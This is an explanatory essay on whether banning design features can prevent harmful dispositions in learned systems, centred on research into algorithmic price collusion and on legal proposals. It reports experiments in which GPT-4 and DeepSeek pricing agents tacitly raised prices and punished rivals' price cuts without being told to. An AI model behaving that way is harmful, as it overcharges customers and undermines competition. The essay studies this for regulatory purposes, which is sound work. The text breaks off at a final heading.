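# Can dangerous dispositions in learned systems be banned by design features?

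## What does it mean to ban a disposition by design features?

A feature-based ban prohibits systems for having a listed design feature, not for what they have done. Legislators and scholars have considered such bans for pricing software, malicious code and artificial intelligence (AI) models, to stop harmful behaviour before it occurs. The approach suits some kinds of software much better than others.

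Suppose two online booksellers stock the same titles, and one runs a program whose code sets today's price to whatever the rival charged yesterday. Economists call this rule tit-for-tat. If both sellers follow it and both start high, prices stay high, because when one undercuts the other, the other matches the lower price the next day. An inspector who suspects the rule can find it in the code.

Now suppose that nobody has told the program to match a rival's price. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes a manager who adopts software that tries out pricing rules to find the most profitable one, while a competitor's manager independently does the same. Profits dip a little at first, then prices and profits rise at both firms. Neither manager understands the software or foresaw the result. Each program may well have come to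 match its rival's price, but no line of code contains that instruction, so a law banning the instruction would not apply.

### How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

Harrington considers a small market in which each of two sellers can charge either a low price or a high one. Last period's pair of prices gives four possible situations. For each situation, a seller's pricing program stores two numbers, which are its current estimates of how well the low price and the high price perform there. This makes eight numbers in all. Every period, the program finds the current situation, charges the price with the larger number, and uses the resulting profit to adjust that number, leaving the other seven unchanged.

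After many periods, the numbers might lead the system to charge whichever price, high or low, its rival charged last. This strategy is tit-for-tat, stored as eight numbers instead of a sentence. These numbers are called parameters, and a learned system is one whose behaviour comes from parameters set by training, not from rules written by a programmer.

With eight parameters, an inspector can still work out the rule. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. Their parameters are the strengths, or weights, of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that during training the model processes an example, and if it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance. The first stage, pre-training, repeats this over billions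 or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Harrington notes that the link between such a network's code and any particular choice is too complex to work out by reading.

Developers then train the resulting model further. In fine-tuning they use a narrower set of data, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning they give positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. The pricing program is a small example of this, with profit as the reward. For a language model, the feedback may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check that a mathematical answer is correct. Developers usually alternate between this training and testing until the results meet their specifications. They choose the data, the layout of the network, the amount of computation and the reward, but training sets the weights, and developers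 learn what their choices have produced largely by running the system.

### Dispositions, capabilities and design features

A disposition is a system's tendency to behave in a certain way when certain conditions arise. An object can have a disposition even if it never behaves that way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains. A glass, for example, is fragile even while it stands untouched on a shelf. Philosophers call the blow that would break it the stimulus and the shattering the manifestation. For the pricing program, the stimulus is a rival's price cut and the manifestation is a cut in reply. A program could have this disposition for years in a market where no rival ever cut its price, and its sales records would contain no trace of it.

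*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) rejects the simple conditional definition of a disposition, on which a thing has the disposition if it would give the response on meeting the stimulus. Lewis credits the refutation to C. B. Martin, who imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before contact. Current flows when the conductor touches the wire, although the wire was dead until the device acted. Other philosophers added the case of a glass in packing material. The glass survives a blow, but they hold that it is still fragile and that the packing only masks its fragility.

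Both cases have counterparts in software. A pricing program that keeps learning can change its pricing rule during the events that would reveal it. Developers also often add a filter that blocks a model's harmful outputs. The filter works much like packing, because the model keeps its tendency to produce those outputs and will show it again if someone removes the filter. Some philosophers reply that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. A legislator does not have to settle that dispute, but still has to decide whether a rule covers the model alone or the model with its filter.

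Capability is what a system can do when someone tries to get it to, as distinct from what it tends to do. Researchers who measure AI behaviour make the same distinction and usually call the tendency a "propensity", as in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. It can produce the best allocation when those factors are absent, but tends not to when they are present.

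In the standard model, more capability always raises the chance of success at a task, whereas a system can have too much or too little of a tendency. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system takes the $500 gamble and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, so only systems with moderate risk aversion choose well. A rule against a tendency therefore has to specify how much of it is too much, and in what conditions.

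The same researchers used prompts to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four such tendencies. Tendencies estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. The method also matters for feature-based bans, because a written prompt was enough to shift a model's behaviour without changing its architecture, training data or weights. The tendencies were mild, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so the experiment does not show how easily a prompt would shift a dangerous one.

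European regulators already use the distinction. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. One such propensity is a tendency to hallucinate, or present invented information as fact.

A design feature is a property that the builder fixes and that someone can check without watching the system behave. Examples are the system's inputs, architecture, training data, reward and training compute (the amount of computation used to train it). A tendency to match a rival's price is not a design feature, however early the builder discovers it. Banning a disposition by design features means prohibiting a feature, such as a certain input, in the expectation that this will also remove the disposition.

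### Where a rule can attach

Legislators can aim a rule at a system's design, its training, the finished system's behaviour, or the purpose someone uses it for.

A requirement that cars have headlights is a rule about design. The EU's AI Act regulates training by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes. Further legal duties apply when the amount of computation used in training exceeds a set threshold. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates finished behaviour by providing for what Reed and colleagues call "effectively a driving test" for self-driving vehicles. The AI Act also regulates purpose, since it prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. *An Overview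 of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) observes that the Act's prohibitions sort technologies by what they do, without naming the technologies themselves. A network banned from reading employees' emotions falls outside this particular ban if its owner uses it on a cinema audience.

Feature-based bans apply to a system's design or its training. Older writing on regulation has a similar division. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer distinguish technology-based and performance-based rules from a less studied kind, which requires organisations to plan towards a public goal but lets them choose how to reach it.

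The boundary between design rules and performance rules is not always firm. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, discusses an example from a 1988 American court case: a rule that a driver must be able to see in the dark is not very different from a rule that the car must have lights. The centre replies that technology may one day offer a cheaper way to see. Until then, the two rules have much the same effect, because lights are the practical way to see in the dark and everyone understands how they work. Researchers have no such settled understanding of how the reward or data used to train a neural network produces its tendencies.

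### Four conditions for a ban to work

A feature-based ban can do its job only if the feature meets four conditions.

1. Nearly all dangerous systems have it. Otherwise the ban leaves much of the danger on the market.
2. Few harmless systems have it. A program needs a rival's past prices in order to match them, but an honest seller may use the same data to estimate demand, and a ban on that input would hit both.
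3. An inspector can check for it. For some features static testing is enough, which means examining code or parameters without running the system. Others, such as training data, leave the inspector dependent on the developer's records, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers and the public know little about how developers build most advanced models. The alternative is dynamic testing: running the system on chosen inputs and recording what it does. A rule that needs dynamic testing is really a rule about behaviour.
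4. It stays informative once builders have a reason to avoid it. Harrington gives an example from lending and insurance. A company can remove race from the data on which it trains a system, and the system may still infer race from residential location, income and education.

The likelihood ratio measures how well a design feature separates dangerous systems from harmless ones. It is the share of dangerous systems that a ban on the feature catches, divided by the share of harmless systems that it catches. The measure comes from Harrington's proposal to prohibit certain pricing algorithms. A ratio of 1 means that the ban catches both groups at the same rate, so it does no better than banning systems at random.

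Take an invented population of 1,000 systems, of which 50 are dangerous.

| | Has the feature (banned) | Lacks the feature (allowed) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| All | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

The ban catches 45 of 50 dangerous systems (90%) and 190 of 950 harmless ones (20%), so a dangerous system is 4.5 times as likely to be banned as a harmless one. But only 45 of the 235 banned systems (19%) are dangerous.

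The figure is low because dangerous systems are rare. Before checking for the feature, the odds that a given system is dangerous are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Finding the feature multiplies those odds by 4.5, giving 4.5 to 19, a probability of 19%. For at least half of the banned systems to be dangerous, that multiplier would have to be at least 19. A ban that caught the same 45 dangerous systems could then catch at most 45 harmless ones, instead of the current 190.

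Whether 19% is good enough depends on how much harm a dangerous system could do. The ban removes about four harmless systems for every dangerous one. That may be justified if a single dangerous system could kill many people, but may be excessive if it would only add a few cents to the price of a book. A regulator also shouldn't simply choose the feature with the highest ratio. A feature found in five of the dangerous systems and one of the harmless ones has a ratio of 95, but banning it would leave 45 dangerous systems in use. Harrington gives the same warning.

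Builders might respond to the ban by redesigning 25 of the 45 dangerous systems that have the feature, so that these lose it but stay dangerous. The feature would then remain in 20 of the 50 dangerous systems, or 40%, and the ratio would fall to 2. Fewer than one in ten of the banned systems would be dangerous, and 30 dangerous systems would be legal. If half of the 190 harmless systems with the feature were also redesigned to remove it, the ratio would rise to 4. A regulator who watched only the ratio would think the ban had almost recovered, even though the same 30 dangerous systems would still be legal.

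All this arithmetic requires a count of the dangerous systems. Fry, drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, argues that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainties, where nobody can calculate how likely or how severe a bad outcome is. If a harm has not yet happened, regulators have to estimate the ratio from experiments or by judgement.

### The case for and the case against

Supporters of feature-based bans can point first to legal certainty. Harrington argues that the law cannot deter managers who do not know when they are breaking it, and that courts without a defined test will clear some guilty firms and condemn some innocent ones. The test he has in mind checks a pricing rule for prohibited properties, and may involve running the program. His argument may be even stronger for design features, because the builder chooses them and knows about them before the system makes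 its first sale.

Feature-based bans are also attractive because they can apply before a disposition shows itself. A rule that waits for harm can come too late, especially for models with published weights, which nobody can recall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early risk ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Policymakers who adopt a feature-based ban act early and accept the first of these risks.

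Such a ban also removes the need to prove intent. Harrington's two managers made no agreement and foresaw nothing, so they are hard to hold liable under a competition law that punishes agreements. If the law banned a feature, the authorities would only need to show that the program had it.

Critics reply that a list written in advance will be both too wide and too narrow. Reed and colleagues make this complaint about the AI Act. A requirement that works for credit scoring in a bank may be quite wrong for content moderation on a platform, while risks that nobody anticipated in 2024, such as AI-generated deepfakes, are missed. Compliance tends to become a matter of ticking boxes, and whether this improves safety depends on how well the regulator predicted the harms. Reed and colleagues are criticizing duties to test, document and report, not bans on features. But the complaint has at least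 as much force against bans, because a misjudged duty mostly wastes effort, while a misjudged ban takes a useful product off the market. It would defeat such bans wherever every feature that serves the harm also serves ordinary business. Harrington accepts that his own approach would then be empty, though he thinks pricing is probably not such a case.

The remaining objection is that developers may avoid the ban, even unintentionally. Deleting a written price-matching instruction deletes the behaviour, but when a developer drops a forbidden input from a learned system, training may reconstruct it from other inputs. How much this matters depends on whether the feature produces the disposition or only accompanies it. If the disposition cannot arise without the feature, removing the feature also removes the danger, as the legislator intended. If the two merely tend to occur together, removing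 the feature leaves the danger in place and makes it harder to spot. An inspector can tell which case applies to a written rule by reading the code, but a learned system requires experiments, and the results for a pricing program with eight numbers may not hold for a model with billions of weights.

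## Which design features lead pricing algorithms to collude?

Pricing programs are well suited to testing feature-based bans because an economist can train thousands of them in a simulated market, change one feature and train them again. Access to the rival's past prices is the natural feature to test first, because tit-for-tat requires it. Whether this access leads to collusion depends partly on the definition of collusion.

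### High prices are not always collusion

Harrington defines collusion by how sellers respond to each other, not by the price they charge. Sellers collude when they follow a reward-punishment scheme, in which each answers a rival's high prices with high prices and a rival's price cuts with low ones. A seller that undercuts its rivals gains customers today but loses profit later, so it does better to keep its price high. The result is a supracompetitive price, meaning one above what sellers would charge without coordination.

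Supracompetitive prices can arise without collusion. Harrington gives the example of a government that sets a minimum price after sellers lobby for it. Pricing programs may also keep prices high because they have learned badly and are missing a chance to profit from a price cut. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) expect such mistakes to matter little to competition authorities, because firms would soon drop software that priced so poorly. But customers pay too much while the mistake lasts, and in some experiments the programs never correct it.

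### How Q-learning sets a price

Most of the experiments use Q-learning. Harrington's program is a small example. It distinguishes four situations, called states, and stores eight numbers, called Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the total present and future profit from charging a given price in a given state.

Harrington gives these profits for one period in a market with two prices:

| | Rival charges low | Rival charges high |
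|---|---|---|
| Seller charges low | 2 | 6 |
| Seller charges high | 1 | 4 |

The two sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns more this period by charging the low price, whatever the other does. If they compete, they therefore both charge the low price and earn 2 each, although they would earn 4 each if both charged the high price.

The program normally charges the price with the higher Q-value in its current state, which is the pair of prices from the last period. With a small probability ε, it explores by picking a price at random instead. Without exploration, it might never retry a price that had once done badly. However it chose the price, it then updates only that price's Q-value.

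The update rule is:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the new experience gets. The discount factor δ sets how much next period's profit counts today.

Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.9 and both sellers charged high last period. In that state the program's value for the low price is 32 and its value for the high price is 30, so it undercuts. The rival is still charging high, and the program earns 6. It now faces a new state, in which it has just undercut its rival. Suppose its best value there is only 20, which is what earning 2 in every period would be worth, because past undercutting has led to long runs of low prices. The update is then:

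0.9 × 32 + 0.1 × (6 + 0.9 × 20) = 28.8 + 2.4 = 31.2

The value of the undercut fell even though it brought in the largest profit available. If nothing else changed, two more undercuts from the same state would lower the value to 30.5 and then 29.8. Since 29.8 is below 30, the program would keep its price high from then on. If the rival never reacted to price cuts, and the new state were also worth 32, the same update would give 32.3 and the program would keep undercutting. Nobody has to program it to avoid retaliation, because the rival's reactions enter the table through the value of the next state.

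A Q-learning program is guaranteed to eventually find the best policy if its environment stays fixed and it explores enough. That guarantee no longer holds when a rival is also learning, so economists have had to run simulations to find out what happens.

### The founding experiment

Harrington reports results from an early version of Calvano and colleagues' study, which used the two-price market. The programs began with values that made them price competitively, and learned over a million periods in each of 1,000 simulations. They used some form of collusive strategy more than half of the time and plain competition 18.3% of the time. Learning to collude took 165,000 periods on average, which is about 115 days if prices change every minute and about 450 years if they change once a day.

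The published experiment used a richer market. Two sellers offered similar but not identical products and chose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price (the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit). The state was again the last pair of prices, so each program had 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. The programs priced entirely at random at first and explored less over time. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and each setting ran for 1,000 sessions.

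Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a profit gain, which is 0% when the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% when they earn the monopoly profit. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, and the average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination.

High profits alone would not show collusion in Harrington's sense, so the researchers also looked for punishment. They forced one trained program to undercut the other for a single period, then let both programs run. The other program cut its price in response. For example, it went from 1.78 to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The undercut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases.

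Calvano and colleagues found that after small price cuts, both programs lowered their prices further, below the level of the original cut, before raising them again. The return alone would not show that the programs were punishing the cut, since any stable system drifts back to its resting point after a disturbance. The further drop is evidence of punishment, because a punishment has to impose a loss, while a system that was only settling back would not be expected to move further away first.

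The researchers also ran the programs in conditions where collusion made no sense. When δ fell to 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the gain dropped to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices also gained little. Some of these remaining gains came from the price grid, since rounding the competitive price up to the next available one alone produces a gain of about 12%. Adding competitors weakened collusion but didn't end it. The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

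### High prices without memory

Other programs have reached prices far above the competitive level without any memory, so memory of rivals' prices may not be the decisive feature, though it appears to be in these results.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) simulated two sellers of an identical product that cost 2 to make and that buyers would take at any price up to 10. The cheaper seller won every customer, so the competitive price was just above 2. The sellers' pricing programs kept no record of past prices and gave future profits no weight, so they could not punish a rival for undercutting. Even so, the median final price across 100 runs was 8.34, and no run ended below 5.06.

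The programs colluded because each updated only the value of the price it had just charged. All prices started with values above any possible profit, so each program tried one price after another and lowered each price's value when the profit fell short. A price that happened to be above the rival's at the time earned nothing and got a very low value. Eventually both programs charged the same high price, shared the customers, and earned more than the value stored for any other price, so they kept charging it. A slightly lower price would now have won the whole market, but neither program tried it again because its stored value dated from a time when the rival was cheaper.

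Asker and colleagues then changed only the way the programs update. After each period, the new version calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updated all the values. The price fell to 2.13 in all 100 runs within about 105 periods. A weaker change, in which the program used only the fact that a higher price cannot sell more units, did nearly as well, with a median of 2.13 again and a highest result of 3.84. The full calculation required more data, namely the rival's current price, so access to that price helped to keep prices down here.

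*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows a second way that programs can arrive at high prices, and derives mathematically when this happens. Its programs also have no memory, but they never stop exploring. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each hold $2 and can put it into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally between the players. Contributing corresponds to setting a high price, and withholding to setting a low one.

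At g = 1.8, two contributors get $3.60 each, a player who withholds while the other contributes gets $3.80, and two players who withhold get $2 each. Suppose both programs are contributing. One withholds at random, earns $3.80 and starts withholding regularly, and the other soon follows. Both now earn $2, and their estimates of the value of withholding fall quickly because they update them in nearly every period. They rarely contribute, so their estimates of the value of contributing stay where they were when both were contributing. The estimates for withholding soon drop below those for contributing, both programs switch back at almost the same moment, and the cycle restarts. The programs explore independently, but the errors in their estimates keep them synchronized. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

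The cycle depends on exploration being rare. For programs that start with identical values, and in a continuous-time approximation of the learning process, Banchio and Mantegazza show that cooperation always dies out once ε reaches

1 − √((2 − g) / g)

This threshold is about 0.18 at g = 1.2 and 0.67 at g = 1.8, so breaking up joint high prices takes more exploration when there is more to gain from them. Below the threshold, the result depends on the starting values. Programs that update all their values at the same speed don't fall into the cycle, which agrees with Asker and colleagues' findings.

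Calvano's memoryless programs gained little, and Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, attribute the difference from Asker's results to how the programs explored. Asker's programs explored mechanically, working through prices with inflated starting values, while Calvano's explored at random. That can't be the full explanation, because Banchio and Mantegazza's programs also explore at random, though rarely. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes added random exploration for twice as long as the programs had needed to settle, but this had only limited success in lowering prices. Adding competitors lowered prices more, and with five sellers that ignored future profits, prices showed little tendency to stay above the competitive level.

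Asker and colleagues also tested programs with memory, which took account of past prices and future profits. Prices rose above the competitive level even with the full calculation, though much less than without it. Comparing these runs with the memoryless ones, they concluded that a significant part of the price rise was unrelated to punishment. A program can therefore punish price cuts and also overcharge by mistake.

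All these programs learn a table of values. Many firms instead estimate a demand curve from sales data. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) compares "oblivious" sellers, which leave their rivals' prices out of the estimate, with "informed" sellers, which include them. With a standard amount of exploration, two oblivious sellers in the same simulated market ended near the competitive price in one run, near the collusive price in another, and in between in a third. When all the sellers were informed, prices converged to the competitive level. Informed sellers also earned more than oblivious ones in the same market, so a profit-seeking firm has reason to use its rivals' prices to estimate demand, which does customers no harm.

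### When sellers change prices at different times

In nearly all of this work, the sellers set their prices at the same moment. Real shops don't. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, tested how much the results depend on that assumption. In their simulation, each seller changes its price at random times, and whenever one does, the other changes its price at the same instant with probability q. The sellers always change prices together at q = 1 and do so independently at q = 0.

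The researchers compared three versions of Q-learning using a collusion index that, like Calvano's profit gain, runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price.

| Information about the rival | Prices change together (q = 1) | Prices change independently (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | High prices if exploration is rare | Roughly competitive |
| Its average price since the program's own last change | High prices, with punishment | Barely above random pricing, with hardly any punishment |
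| Its current price | High prices, with punishment | Still high prices, with punishment |

Coupling explains the top row. Suppose both sellers are charging low prices, and one program's value for the low price drops enough that it switches to the high price. If the rival switches at the same moment, both earn well and the high price gains value. If the rival stays low for a while, the high price earns little and the program abandons it. Conjeaud and colleagues showed this by letting two memoryless programs learn in step for 100,000 updates and then making their timing independent. The programs stopped returning to high prices together and ended up charging low prices most of the time.

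To detect punishment in the other two versions, the researchers forced price cuts on trained and untrained programs and checked whether a clustering method could tell their reactions apart. At q = 0, it consistently could when the programs had the rival's current price, but hardly could when they had only an average. An average makes a price cut harder to detect, and a late reaction to an unclear signal is a poor punishment. There were only ten training runs for each value of q, so the contrast between the two versions is more reliable than the exact level at any given q.

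Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, most academic studies associate the rule with higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also publishes station prices for drivers but lets each station choose when to change them, and publication appears to have helped competition there. The comparison is rough because the two countries differ in many other ways, and people as well as programs set these prices. Algorithmic pricing has also raised sellers' margins in Germany, so independent timing does not guarantee low prices.

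### Would competing firms run such programs?

Sceptics mainly object that these results come from badly designed or unrealistic software. Abada and Lambin, as summarised by Conjeaud and colleagues, attribute "seemingly collusive outcomes" to a lack of exploration. If they are right, better engineering would remove the high prices. The evidence mostly supports them for programs without memory. It supports them less for programs with memory, since Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain tended to be largest when exploration was extensive.

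Epivent and Lambin raise a different doubt, which Conjeaud and colleagues also report. They found that Q-learning programs cut their prices after a rival's price rise as well as after a price cut, even when the programs had settled on prices below the competitive level. A seller that was enforcing high prices would have no reason to punish a rise. This finding makes the forced price cut a less decisive test than it first appeared, but it doesn't explain why the cuts in Calvano's experiment were almost always unprofitable.

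Programs may also stop colluding once they leave the market in which they trained. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusive prices gave way to competitive ones when programs faced opponents they had not trained with. Calvano and colleagues also found that the profit gain fell at first, from 85% to about 20%, when they paired trained programs that had not trained together. But these programs kept learning, and the gain recovered most of its former level in less than a tenth of the original training time. So a firm that trains its program privately and then freezes it is unlikely to collude with a rival whose program it did not train against, but this is less certain if the program keeps learning.

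In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of a pricing algorithm's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor as a game between two designers, each seeking the highest average profit. Each designer had 1,000 possible settings, and the researchers simulated all one million pairings 40 times each. In only one pairing could neither designer earn more by changing only their own settings, and it produced noisy prices slightly above the competitive level. In all the highly collusive pairings, the two designers used different settings, and at least one could have earned more by switching. The researchers conclude that strong collusion between algorithms needs someone to coordinate the settings, such as a platform that supplies pricing software to competing sellers.

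Their result depends on how designers judge success. The simulated markets lasted 40,000 rounds, and profits counted from the first round, so slow exploration lost more profit than it later earned back. Calvano's programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn and were judged only on their final behaviour. A firm that can do most of the training offline is closer to Calvano's case. But competing firms may not choose Q-learning at all. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) finds that a seller facing a learning rival often earns more with a simple fixed rule, such as undercutting the lowest price, than with a learning program of its own.

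### Language models that set prices

Slow learning is much less of an obstacle for large language models than for Q-learning, because they are already trained and take instructions in ordinary language. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had them set prices in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Garra (2026) describes this experiment and repeats it with a different model in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*.

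Fish and colleagues used a market like Calvano's, with two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4. In each period, an agent received the market history of the previous 100 periods and its own notes from the period before, then wrote new notes and set a price. The agents could not communicate. The researchers compared two prompts, and in both they told the agents to seek the highest long-run profit. In one, they also warned against anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged exploration and mentioned that a price below the competitor's can increase sales.

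Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts within 300 periods. They were substantially higher under the first prompt, where some exceeded the monopoly price. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or coordination. The agents tended to raise their prices after a rival raised its own and to lower them after a rival's cut, as a reward-punishment scheme requires. This tendency was stronger under the first prompt. In their notes, the agents also expressed concern about price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers rewound finished runs, inserted text about avoiding a price war, and restarted them. The agents then charged significantly more.

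Prompt wording had the same effect on Garra's agents, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, but their prices were lower. Under the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% above the monopoly price. Under the second, 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. So the choice of model matters as well as the prompt. Garra also added a warning to the agents' instructions, which lowered prices, but not all the way to the competitive level. Letting an extra competitor enter the market at random pushed prices below that level. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a review by the British competition authority, cites similar evidence from Keppo and colleagues that a larger and more varied group of agents reduces the risk of collusion.

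A prompt is a design feature, since the builder writes it and an inspector can read it. In the experiments on AI tendencies discussed earlier, prompts shifted fairly harmless traits such as risk aversion, whereas here a change of wording changed the price customers pay. But an inspector reading the more harmful prompt would find only an instruction to protect profits, which any firm might give its sales staff.

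### Is any feature necessary or sufficient?

If collusion means a reward-punishment scheme, then almost by definition a colluding program must receive some information about what its rival did, because otherwise it has nothing to reward or punish. That information need not be the rival's price. Wu and Zeevi point out that where every sale by one seller is a sale lost to the other, a seller's own sales contain a partial signal about its rival. A program denied the rival's price might still react to a sudden loss of customers, much as a lending program can infer race from an address.

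Access to rivals' prices is not enough to make pricing algorithms collude. Calvano's programs had this access but priced almost competitively when they gave little weight to the future. Conjeaud's programs received rivals' prices as an average and did not collude when the sellers changed prices independently. Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers used rivals' prices and reached the competitive price.

If the law is meant to prevent high prices from any cause, no single feature in these experiments was necessary to produce them. The memoryless programs overcharged when they explored too little, updated their estimates only for the price they had charged, and changed prices at the same time as their rivals. Changing either the updating or the timing brought prices down to roughly the competitive level, and more exploration lowered them in some set-ups. A builder controls exploration and updating,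 but timing usually depends on the market.

The features that matter therefore differ between markets. In repeated auctions, such as those for online advertising, everyone bids at once, so programs can learn to collude without any record of their rivals' bids. Online shops change prices at irregular times, which makes this kind of collusion unlikely, but a program there can often read a competitor's current price from its website. In Conjeaud's experiment, programs that could see a rival's current price continued to collude whatever the timing. Both risks fall as the number of sellers grows.

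An inspector could check a program's inputs, update rule and exploration rate without running it. For the version that uses average prices, these checks would not show whether it will collude, because that depends on when its rival changes prices.

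## Can the law prohibit the features that produce collusive pricing?

In the United States, a seller whose pricing program learns on its own to collude probably breaks no law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal statute against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have interpreted all three terms to mean agreements between competitors. As Harrington explains, neither high prices nor a reward-punishment scheme is illegal in itself. Two petrol stations that keep their prices high because each expects the other to match a cut commit no offence, though they would if their owners had agreed on the same prices by phone.

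Courts draw the line there because they cannot see a manager's strategy. If one gas station raises its price and another soon follows, crude oil may have become more expensive for both, or the first station may have been inviting the second to collude. The price records would look the same in either case. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer conceded that such pricing is undesirable but thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy", since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. In practice, successful cases nearly always include evidence that the competitors communicated.

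Learned collusion leaves no such evidence. Harrington's two managers never spoke to each other, and their programs exchanged only prices, which people may lawfully watch and respond to. Harrington doubts that the programs themselves had an agreement, which American case law describes as a "meeting of minds". He cites the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Even if a program did understand something, Harrington thinks few judges would accept that two programs understood each other.

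Some lawyers reply that a firm is responsible for its software and can program it to comply with the Sherman Act. But compliance only requires that the programs not communicate in the forbidden ways, and they already don't. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026), an article in a Georgetown law journal, makes a better case for using existing law. It argues that experts can test algorithms for collusion because they follow predictable rules, and that a court can order a firm to drop an anticompetitive algorithm without setting the firm's prices. Breyer's difficulty would then disappear. The argument is convincing for a program with eight Q-values, but much less so for a neural network.

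### Harrington's prohibition

Harrington also starts from the observation that a program's strategy can in principle be inspected, but he proposes a new offence. He would make certain pricing algorithms illegal *per se*, so prosecutors would not have to prove harm. Under the alternative in American competition law, the "rule of reason", a court weighs a practice's benefits against its effects on competition.

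Harrington illustrates the idea with his two-price market. Suppose the law forbids any pricing rule that depends on the rival's past prices. A program may still charge either price, but it can no longer punish a price cut. Its rival can therefore undercut it in every period without losing anything later, so the high price is no longer stable. Harrington would not use this rule in practice, because real sellers have good reasons to look at their rivals' prices. Researchers would have to work out what to prohibit in a real market.

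Investigators could look for a prohibited property through static or dynamic testing. Static testing works for Q-learning, although reading the table of values becomes laborious when there are many prices and situations. Harrington expects neural networks to require dynamic testing. The tester would feed the program inputs that differ only in the rivals' prices, record how the program's price responds, and repeat this for a representative sample of cost and demand conditions. However, nobody can try all the inputs, and the program may have changed since it set the prices that aroused suspicion. A firm could run the same test on its own software at regular intervals, or constrain the learning process so that it never selects a prohibited rule.

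The property Harrington wants to ban is therefore usually a disposition. In the two-price market it is effectively a design feature, because a builder can comply by deleting the rival's price from the program's inputs. In more complex markets it belongs to the pricing rule that training produced, and the builder may not know about it until someone runs the test.

The proposal depends on the claim that the properties that produce collusion differ from those that make pricing software useful. Harrington lists what firms gain from the software: better estimates of demand, better prices for current conditions, faster adjustment and prices tailored to each customer. None of these requires influencing what rivals will charge later, which is the purpose of a reward-punishment scheme. Some also make collusion harder, because a program that varies its prices to learn about demand is harder to coordinate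 with, and personalised prices are harder for a rival to monitor. Harrington calls this a "first cut" and admits that if it is wrong, the approach is "vacuous", because no list of prohibited properties would have a high likelihood ratio.

To find out, he proposes to train programs in simulated markets and look for properties that appear when prices are high but not when they are competitive. He would then ban those properties in the simulation and train again. He thinks the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the resulting list of banned properties under its power to stop "unfair methods of competition", which does not require an agreement between firms.

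Economists have since done much of the first step, and the results only partly support him. Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers used rivals' prices to estimate demand and ended at the competitive price, so a program can read a rival's price without punishing the rival for cutting it. Punishment is harder to identify in a test, because an honest seller of a similar product will also cut its price after a rival does, since it is losing customers. A tester needs a model of the market to judge whether the cut is larger or longer than that loss would justify. The ban would also miss the memoryless programs that overcharge because they have learned badly, since they have no reward-punishment scheme.

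### What legislators and courts have restricted
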